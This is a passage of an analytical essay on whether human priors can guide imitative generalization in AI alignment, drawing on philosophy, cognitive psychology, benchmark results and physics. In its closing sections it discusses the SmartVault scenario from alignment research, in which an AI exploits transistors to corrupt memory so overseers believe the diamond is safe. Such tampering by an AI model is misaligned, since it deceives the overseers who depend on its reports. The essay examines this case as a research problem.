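The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend Goodman's point to every possible pattern. If four objects are each labelled 0 or 1, there are 16 possible labellings. A learner sees three of the labels and predicts the fourth. Whatever the three labels are, two of the 16 labellings fit them, one with a 0 for the fourth object and one with a 1. Averaged over all 16, every learner is therefore right half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of what past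 cases suggest. The same counting works for any number of objects, so a human prior, a network's inductive bias and a coin toss all average 50% on unseen cases across all possible labellings.

So without some assumption about which patterns are likely, no learning method can do better than another on unseen cases. This doesn't show that all assumptions are equally good. The average gives every labelling the same weight, which is itself a prior. Under that prior, after a million green emeralds, the next one is as likely to be blue as green. If the world has regularities, some priors suit it better than others, and only evidence about the world can show whether human priors are among the better ones. Developers can still rely on tests against held-out data when there is no distribution shift.

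The theorems also don't support the constitutive claim that people's approval makes an assumption correct. They prove only that a learner has to assume something.

### Can people endorse a fallacy on reflection?

If a rule is justified whenever it agrees with the inferences people accept, then people who reason badly but consistently have justified rules. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, argued that such people exist. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Many gamblers bet this way, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think they would reject the principle if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée, who was a professor of philosophy when his textbook *Elements of Logic* first came out, endorsed the principle in an 1874 edition. He wrote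 that if some face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances grow "until they approach very near to certainty".

In another of their examples, psychologists showed people figures like these and asked whether the treatment worked:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

The cure rate is 87.5% in both rows, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment has any effect. Many people still concluded that it helped, citing the large number of patients who had received it and recovered. Stich and Nisbett report that these people were prepared to endorse the rule behind their answer, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely. Stich and Nisbett concede that some of their other cases rest on anecdote, and that many of the experiments reveal little about which rules people would explicitly accept.

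A defender of Goodman could reply that these rules are not in a stable equilibrium, because people drop them after some instruction. Stich and Nisbett agree that instruction often works. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy how past throws could affect later ones without any causal connection, the believers had no answer and became receptive to the correct rule. But Stich and Nisbett also made a few people doubt the correct rule, by arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails after a long run of heads so that the totals come out roughly equal. They stopped before converting anyone, "for obvious moral reasons". They conclude that reflection has no unique outcome, because many people could be guided to accept or reject a large number of rules.

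However, the two arguments they used are not equally good. After ten heads in a row, a fair coin will on average give 495 heads in the next 990 tosses, for a total of 505 in 1,000, or 50.5%. The share of heads approaches one half because the later tosses far outnumber the first ten, without any extra tails. Someone who thought for longer, or asked a statistician, would probably realize this. So the experiment shows that a little reflection with a bad teacher can mislead people, but not what they would conclude after a lot of reflection under good conditions.

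The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments could never show ordinary people to be irrational. Stich (1985) sets out Cohen's reasoning in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* A theory of how people ought to reason has to start from intuitions about particular cases, which Cohen describes as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge. A psychological theory of people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, starts from the same intuitions and idealizes them in the same way, so the two theories have to match. When people make mistakes, the fault is in their performance, much as a tired or distracted fluent speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence without having lost any knowledge of the language.

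Some experiments fit this view well. In one that Stich describes, only five of 128 university students worked out which cards they had to turn over to test an abstract rule about circles. When the task was to check whether sealed envelopes had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people got it right. We would expect this if people can reason correctly but sometimes fail to do so with unfamiliar material.

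Stich objects that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, as English and Korean speakers differ in their linguistic competence. Nobody asks which linguistic competence is correct, but if reasoning competence varies, Cohen needs a way to choose, and Stich rejects the two obvious ones. Counting each person's competence as right for that person would excuse stupid inferences. Following the majority would mean that if most people ignored regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones), they would be right to do so.

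Cohen might still be right that people's competence is sounder than their performance. But if the same intuitions fix both the standard and the ability, a good match between them doesn't show whether people's conclusions are true. Stich gives two reasons to doubt the argument that evolution made human reasoning reliable because creatures with true beliefs survive more often. First, rats that fall ill from radiation develop an aversion to whatever distinctive food they ate beforehand. Natural selection could favour this habit even if food caused few of the illnesses rats get in the wild, since avoiding harmless food is less harmful than eating poison. Second, a strategy that is reliable in one setting can fail in another. One species of toad learns after a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full.

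The better defence of Goodman is to require wider reflection. A narrow reflective equilibrium makes a person's judgments consistent with a set of principles, which *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares to writing a grammar of a language somebody already speaks. In the wide version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, people adjust their principles and judgments to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. A gambler would then have to reconcile his rule with probability theory, the physics of coins and the objections of statisticians. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes also checking how far bias has influenced the intuitions.

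Stich and Nisbett considered defining a justified rule as one in reflective equilibrium for experts. They rejected the definition because a rebel who says that the experts are wrong may be foolish but is not contradicting himself. On their final account, to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about whose practice is appropriate cannot be resolved rationally, and compared them to political disputes.

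Wide equilibrium handles the gambler's case well, but in a way that undermines the constitutive claim. People who reflect for a limited time on whatever arguments reach them may still endorse a false rule, as Coppée did. If they continue until they have all the relevant facts and have found the flaw in every bad argument, they will reject the gambler's fallacy because it is false. Their approval is then excellent evidence about coins, but an inference about coins is still correct because of how coins behave.

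### Being right by one's own lights

Subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, have another argument for relying on one's own prior. It uses a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts under which people expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. One such rule gives a forecaster who reports probability q a score of 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is p, the expected score is

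1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. Any other report lowers the expected score. So a developer will expect a system to score worse if its probabilities differ from the developer's own.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times. A gambler thinks the next toss has a 0.8 chance of being tails, and a statistician thinks the chance is 0.5.

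| Probability of tails used to calculate the expected score | Gambler reports 0.8 | Statistician reports 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as the gambler believes | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, the actual chance | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The gambler expects to beat the statistician by 0.09 on each toss, but on average he loses by 0.09. He applied the scoring rule correctly but calculated his expected score from the wrong probabilities. The gap between expected and actual scores can be much larger. A guard who has watched the SmartVault's video and is 99% sure that the diamond is there expects to score about 0.99, but will score about 0.02 if it is gone.

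The argument works just as well for a network. In the husky example, the person gave the label "husky" a probability of 0.94 and the network behaved as if it gave 0.23. Whichever probability we use to calculate the expected scores, that one comes out ahead by about 0.50, the square of the difference. A proper scoring rule therefore can't show whose prior is better.

Maximizing expected score doesn't always favour keeping one's own forecast. Suppose a developer has no idea whether some claim is true and gives it a probability of 0.5, for an expected score of 0.75. She expects a network to output either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, and believes its probabilities are well calibrated, so that claims given 0.9 are true nine times in ten. She then expects a score of 0.91 if she adopts the network's forecast, so by her own beliefs she should adopt it. But this depends on her being right about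 the network's calibration, and she has no labels to check that on the hardest questions in D*.

### The diamond and the moral term

Whether the diamond is in the vault is a matter of fact. Suppose a thief swapped it for a copy that no instrument can distinguish from the original, then died without leaving any trace of the theft. People could examine all the remaining evidence for a century and endorse the answer that the diamond is in the vault, and they would be justified but wrong. A defender of the constitutive claim could stipulate that fully reflective people also know where the original went, but then the diamond's location would determine the correct answer and their endorsement would add nothing.

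The constitutive claim is more plausible for moral and conceptual terms. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as generalization out of distribution. People have applied a concept such as honesty to a limited range of cases, which he compares to training data, and philosophy helps them decide how to extend it to unfamiliar ones. He thinks it plausible that many questions about how to extend a concept have no objectively correct answer, even though people care which answer an AI chooses. In his example, different ways of extending our present moral practices might give different verdicts on using pigs in medical experiments, and people may want their own way because it is theirs, without being able to say exactly what it is.

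For this reason, Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it correct philosophy, but leaves open the possibility that some of these questions have objective answers. If they don't, there is no equivalent of the diamond for people to be wrong about when they endorse an answer. Developers also lose a way of checking an AI's work. They can grade forecasts after the events have happened, but in ethics they can at most observe that people have come to agree, which, as Carlsmith notes, doesn't settle whether those people are right.

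Even if reflective endorsement makes an inference correct, an unaided human prior could be wrong, because people change their minds when they reflect. They may also disagree after reflecting, and Carlsmith accepts that we then have to ask "whose version of philosophy?" just as we ask whose values an AI should serve. He also imagines an advanced AI checking whether a certain way of influencing people is manipulative, when it can predict that their answer will depend on how it explains the case. Asking them what they would endorse can't settle the matter until someone has decided which explanations are fair, and that decision already requires a view about what counts as manipulation. Similarly, what Stich and Nisbett's subjects came to believe depended partly on which argument a professor gave them.

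Carlsmith's point about strange drives applies to concepts too, so a system with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might still be honest in all the cases that matter. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that most of the worst things it could do, such as killing everyone, are bad. He adds that some borderline cases matter less because they are borderline. If someone who values life can't decide whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, a mistake about it may not matter much. He regards manipulation as an exception, because AIs could face hard cases of it constantly and a systematic mistake could be catastrophic.

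A question can also have both a factual and a conceptual part. If a thief grinds the diamond to powder and leaves the powder behind, people can know where every grain is and still disagree about whether the diamond is in the vault. Carlsmith suspects that once science has changed its account of what exists, there may be no true answer about whether some concepts still apply. This affects the case that Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not solve, in which the best Z describes the world without anything that corresponds to a diamond. People may have to decide for themselves, at least in part, what in such a description should count as a diamond. But once they have decided, whether the diamond is still in the vault is a matter of fact, and they can be wrong however long they reflect.

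## How accurate are human priors where they can be tested?

Researchers can test human priors on matters of fact, and people do well on quantities from daily life. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to guess, for example, how long a 61-year-old man will live, or how much a film will earn if it has taken $10 million so far. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects by intuition.

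Griffiths and Tenenbaum judged the answers against the predictions of an ideal Bayesian forecaster. The forecaster's prior came from public records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films. For the likelihood, they assumed that each question asks about a film or life at a random point in its total. If T is the final total and t is the amount so far, every t between 0 and T then has the same probability density, 1/T. Multiplying this by the prior gives the posterior of T, up to a constant, and the forecaster's best guess is the median of that posterior.

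The best guess depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans cluster around 75 years, with a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess is about 75 for a man of 18 or 39 and only slightly more than 96 for a man of 96. Most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the best guess for a film's total is about 1.5 times its earnings to date. For the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, the prior is roughly proportional to T·e^(−T/β), where β sets the scale. Multiplying by 1/T leaves e^(−T/β), and the median is then t + β ln 2, where t is the number of years the pharaoh has already ruled. The best guess therefore adds the same number of years whatever t is.

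The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the forecaster's for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. For the reigns of pharaohs, which they probably knew little about, their answers had the right form but were too high, so their prior had the right shape but too large a scale. The historical scale, β, is about 9.3, which adds 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already reigned. Another 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, which implies a β of 17.9 and adds 12.4 years.

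Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the median answers in the 2006 study could look nearly optimal even if each student relied on only a few remembered cases. Individual ignorance matters less to a developer who trains a network on many people's ratings, since the network learns from the whole group. More broadly, Marcus and Davis (2013) questioned whether people reason near-optimally in general, and argued that such findings depend on which tasks and models researchers choose. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) agreed that a claim of optimality requires strong constraints on the model. The 2006 study had such a constraint for most of its questions, because it took its priors from records rather than from the students' answers. But nobody knew the true distribution of telephone waiting times, so the researchers fitted that prior to the answers, and the good fit is no evidence that people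 were right.

### Priors in unfamiliar games

People also use priors to decide what to try first. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that changed how things looked or responded but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

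| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces that work alike no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
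| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects are gone | 20 | 40 |

The general idea that distinct objects are worth investigating helped players more than knowing what a key is for. Players also did worse with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, so a wrong prior hurt their play more than having no information about what the objects were.

To check whether changing the pictures had simply made the game harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, on altered versions of a simpler game. Hiding the objects, their meaning or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The agent took almost twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar, perhaps because its type of network has a built-in bias towards visual similarity. Many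 people dropped out of the hardest human version, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average may reflect unusually persistent players.

A designer who expects players to recognize a key will make a game that rewards them for recognizing it. Dubey and colleagues also made a game that didn't reward players' expectations, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The players' prior was reasonable, but by acting on it they missed the evidence that would have corrected it.

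The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, built a larger set of games around human priors (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The designers used only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, basic geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals. Players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. An AI's score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needs and *a* is the number the AI needs. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person therefore scores 1%. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Designers reworked games that did not meet this standard.

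At the launch in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games without a harness. A harness is the software that passes a game to a model and manages the model's memory. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% on the same set with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. With that harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

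Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the two scores were obtained under different conditions. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and compression greatly improved Sol's results.

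It is unclear how much of the early human advantage came from better priors about rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI agent with a custom harness cleared 143 of 183 public levels. On the levels it cleared, it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as people did. The paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to perception. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game when researchers gave it a better harness. But it stayed at 0% on another, and public games are easier than the private ones, and developers can more easily tailor systems to them.

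*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) may offer more direct evidence about what people expect. It collects 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people who spoke their thoughts aloud, but it leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often human priors mislead players. Greater efficiency in such games is no longer a reason to prefer human priors to a network's. Astra may have learned many of those priors from human writing, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

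### Base rates, conjunctions and confidence

In other experiments, people knew the relevant prior but largely ignored it, an error called base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group the reverse. Participants then read some of the sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The average estimate was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, so an estimate of 50% in the first group corresponds to 84% in the second. Without a sketch, people correctly answered 30% or 70%, but an uninformative sketch moved the median answer to 50% in both groups.

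The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

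People can also be too sure of what they know. Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked Harvard students to estimate unknown quantities by giving ranges they were 98% certain contained the true values. About 43% of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Training with feedback roughly halved the error rate.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks such experiments often present information in a form that people rarely meet. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is easier to find with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Another 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women with positive results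 have cancer, or about 8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people reasoned correctly on 16% of problems stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies.

Later studies confirmed the effect but found lower accuracy overall. In a meta-analysis of 35 articles, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that an average of 4% of answers were correct when problems used probabilities and 24% when they used natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. Presentation also affects answers to the engineer problem. When Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had participants draw the sketches at random themselves, the participants took more account of the base rate.

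Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that people given the Linda problem may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and that asking how many women out of 100 fit each description should remove the error. Some experiments found large reductions. But when Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested this together, with Hertwig defending Gigerenzer's side, asking for frequencies did not reliably eliminate the error. A preregistered replication with 1,032 participants (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) found the error again for Linda but not for James, another character from the 2001 study, so the error is real but depends on the case.

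Gigerenzer's objection is stronger for overconfidence. Researchers may pick general-knowledge questions because the obvious answer is wrong, which makes sensible people look overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points on a selected set of general-knowledge questions, but the two were almost equal when people judged which city was larger in randomly chosen pairs of German cities. A review by Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) found an average excess of 9 points in studies with selected questions and 1 point in those with representative ones. Question selection does not explain away the students' narrow ranges, since people tend to be much more overconfident when they produce a range than when they choose between two answers.

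He also argues that a simple rule can be the best one when data are scarce. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested it on 20 real data sets. On new cases it was right 71% of the time, against 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues. Ignoring information can improve generalization because a rule with fewer numbers to estimate is less likely to fit accidents in the data. However, the researchers tested the rule by computer, so its success does not show that people choose the right cue.

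### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared professional judgment with statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on the criteria, on questions such as who would reoffend or succeed in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and that the professionals' experience made little difference. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

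These formulas were fitted to known outcomes, which developers won't have for the hardest questions in D*. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is more relevant to imitative generalization because his formulas were fitted only to judges' ratings. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and rated each patient as more likely to be neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

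On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models of the psychologists correlated 0.31. Robyn Dawes, who compared several such studies in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), gives 0.34 for a formula that weighted all the scores equally and 0.46 for one fitted to the diagnoses. The models did slightly better than the psychologists because a model always gives the same answer to the same scores, while a person may be tired, distracted or influenced by the previous case. The models still fell well short of the fitted formula because they copied the psychologists' mistaken weights.

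The same should happen when a network learns to imitate human plausibility ratings. Suppose every rating on a scale of 0 to 100 is the correct value plus a bias b that all the raters share and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings then has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If b is 10 and σ is 20, a single rating is typically off by about 22 points and the average of 100 ratings by 10.2. More ratings cannot bring the error below 10. A network trained to predict ratings as closely as possible learns something like this average, so it can be more accurate than the typical person who trained it while keeping their shared bias. A network trained on the students' answers about pharaohs would consistently predict reigns that were too long.

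Some apparent noise in human judgments may also be knowledge. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema until he breaks his leg. An observer would change the forecast, but a formula without a variable for broken legs would not. Goldberg's weighted sums could not represent such exceptions. A large network could learn them from enough human ratings, though it would need more data to distinguish a rare insight from a careless answer.

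### Combining people with AI

If people and machines make different errors, a combination might do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with 370 results, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decisions and showed more promise in creating content. According to MIT Sloan's account, they were more likely to help where people outperformed the AI. The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because most of its experiments involved systems much weaker than those of 2026.

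Two experiments show why people may fail to benefit from a good AI system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

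These results concern people deciding what to do with an AI's answer, which is a different task from judging a debate or a written critique. But they suggest that letting a person overrule an AI that knows more can make decisions less accurate. A developer might still want the person to have that power for safety.

### Errors in the prior, the updating and the report

The students who overestimated pharaohs' reigns and the players who went straight to the princess had mistaken priors. Contrary evidence in D can correct such mistakes, but careful arithmetic and consistent ratings can't.

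Base-rate neglect is a mistake in updating. The participants could state the proportion of engineers, but stopped using it once they had a sketch to read. The radiologists made a similar mistake with the AI's predictions. Imitative generalization may not prevent this mistake. A machine combines the prior with the likelihood, but people still have to judge P(y | x, Z). If Z includes the claim that 30% of the men are engineers and x is a sketch of one of them, the labeller faces Kahneman and Tversky's original problem and may neglect the base rate too.

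Goldberg's psychologists gave inconsistent reports, and training on many ratings largely removes that sort of error. The error in the Linda problem is harder to classify. No consistent prior makes a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, so people either understood the question differently or reported how well the description fitted instead of how probable it was. Whether or not people would endorse the fallacy on reflection, it could distort Prior(Z). Suppose a longer version of Z adds 20 claims, each with a probability of 0.9 given everything before it. The probability that all 20 are true is about 0.12, so the longer version should lose about 2.1 points in the search. If the added details make it sound more convincing, raters may instead score it higher than the short version.

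Overconfidence is also partly a reporting error, in which people have a reasonable sense of the answer but attach too high a number to it. This error could lead the search to the wrong Z. Suppose one version of Z lets people answer 80% of two-way questions correctly, but they always claim to be 99% sure. Their average log-probability for the correct answer is 0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.01, or −0.93. With another version, they are right only 70% of the time but state 70% confidence, which gives −0.61. Over 1,000 examples, the worse version scores about 318 points higher, while a prior of 99 to 1 in favour of the better one offsets fewer than 5 of those points. Developers could correct people's stated confidence by comparing it with the labels in D, but they would then be fitting part of the human judgment to D, and the same correction might not be right for D*.

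## Do human priors fail in unfamiliar science?

Developers would most want to use imitative generalization on subjects outside everyday experience, where people's expectations may be wrong. People make mistakes even in simple physics. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube lying flat. The ball rolls in a straight line because no sideways force acts on it once it is out. Many students drew a path that kept curving for a while. McCloskey compared their reasoning to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

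It is less clear that the students held a wrong theory. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) showed people correct and incorrect paths of the same ball, either moving or in still pictures, and adults did better when they saw the motion. Some psychologists think people answer such questions by remembering similar events, and mention something like impetus only afterwards to justify the answer. If so, people may use a worse prior when rating a written hypothesis than when watching a ball. Developers could show raters a simulation of what a candidate Z predicts, at least when the prediction is something a person can watch.

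Scientific training doesn't remove early intuitions. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, had 150 college students judge 200 statements as true or false. Science and untrained intuition agreed on half the statements and conflicted on the other half, according to Scientific American. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" as a matched pair. People were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements. Shtulman concludes that scientific knowledge masks the first intuition rather than replacing it, according to Occidental College, where he works.

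People who answer slowly can still be right, and someone who feels that a bubble weighs nothing may know that it weighs something. But the method needs many plausibility ratings, and if developers pay for quick ones, those ratings may rely more on intuition and less on scientific knowledge.

### How evidence overcomes a poor prior

People with these intuitions still arrived at quantum mechanics, in which electrons have no definite path. Some of them disliked the evidence they collected. The American physicist Robert Millikan doubted Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. He spent about ten years testing the equation Einstein had derived from it for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In 1916 he reported that the equation was right, though he still considered the theory behind it untenable.

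Enough evidence can overcome a bad prior. Suppose physicists give a strange hypothesis odds of 1 to 500,000 against a familiar one, and each new observation is twice as probable under the strange hypothesis as under the familiar one. If the observations are independent, each one doubles the odds by Bayes' rule, so after n observations they are 2ⁿ to 500,000. Since 2¹⁹ is 524,288, the two hypotheses are about equally probable after 19 observations. After 19 more, the odds favor the strange hypothesis by about 550,000 to 1.

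The number of observations depends much more on how well they separate the hypotheses than on the prior:

| How strongly each observation favours the strange hypothesis | Observations needed to overcome odds of 1 to 500,000 |
|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 19 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 138 |
| 1.01 to 1 | 1,319 |
| 1 to 1 | No number is enough |

In the search for Z, this prior lowers the strange hypothesis's score once, by about 13.1 points, and each observation that favors the hypothesis two to one raises it by 0.69. The same imbalance between a one-time penalty and repeated gains made it hard to penalize the instruction to copy a neural network's answers. Here it helps, because a readable hypothesis that predicts D well can get the highest score even if nearly everyone finds it absurd.

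The calculation does assume that somebody has proposed the hypothesis and that people can work out what it predicts. Physicists needed decades to do both. The history of science is also a selective record, since it contains only the strange hypotheses that people eventually found, and nobody knows how many they missed.

### When the error lasts

No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. A hypothesis usually gets no weight because nobody has a way to express it, rather than because people understood it and ruled it out. A search through hypotheses written in English will not find a pattern that English can't express, however much data supports it.

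The error also lasts when two hypotheses make the same predictions about D and differ only on D*. Suppose D contains measurements of the energy of moving cars, and D* asks about electrons at nine-tenths of the speed of light. For an object of mass m and speed v, with c for the speed of light, the two candidate formulas are

Newton: ½mv²

Einstein: mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1).

Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy differ by less than one part in 100 trillion at 30 metres per second, so no practical measurement of a car could favour either. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives more than three times as much energy as Newton's. Someone who knew only about cars would presumably prefer Newton's formula, because it is shorter and doesn't treat the speed of light as special. Measuring a billion more cars would not change that person's mind, and their answers to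 D* would all be wrong.

The success of quantum mechanics is weak evidence for relying on human priors in alignment. Physicists recovered from their bad priors because they could measure the light from hot objects and the spectra of atoms, for which the old and new theories made different predictions. Christiano and Barnes designed their proposal for ties like the one between the two husky rules, where developers would be relying on the prior without such measurements.

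Developers can reduce the problem by running experiments, which in effect move questions from D* into D. In a note to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes accepts that developers can train on a question nobody can answer yet if an experiment would settle it, but she thinks this is unlikely to cover everything a model has learned. For instance, people can't use an experiment to detect tampering that leaves no trace they could recognize.

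The car example doesn't favour the network either, because the network has the same uninformative D and will also be wrong unless its inductive bias happens to lead to Einstein's formula. A human prior is a good guide to huskies because people have long experience of animals and of names for them. Nobody in 1850 had comparable experience of fast electrons, so confidence in people's priors about animals would not have helped anyone predict how those electrons behave.

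### Knowledge that costs more to explain than to learn

People can become familiar with a new subject by studying it, and AI assistants might do most of the studying. Christiano and colleagues examine this idea in their report on latent knowledge. They use "doing science" to mean all the normal ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They also make the optimistic assumption that methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, have produced assistants that honestly report whatever they find.

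Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science", or at least may be for some kinds of knowledge. Gradient descent makes any change that improves a network's predictions, while scientists change their theories in ways they can understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation.

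They illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape a protein folds into. They say that a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well be much more expensive to train than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. They imagine a future in which the best way to learn about biology is to train large networks on biological data, and in which people know little about those networks except that they predict well.

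Christiano and colleagues want a safe method that needs only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system. If explaining takes a hundred times as much computation as predicting, a developer working within that limit can't explain everything the system has learned. In their example, the SmartVault's AI exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. If the best account of the world that people can produce within the limit omits that fact, a model trained on their answers will output that the diamond is safe.

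This argument is about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy for which they can describe one plausible failure, and they don't estimate how often explanations will require more resources than the alternative. Biologists are also better off than the AlphaFold example suggests, because they can compare a predicted shape with laboratory measurements and so use the predictions without an explanation. The SmartVault's owners have no equivalent measurement.

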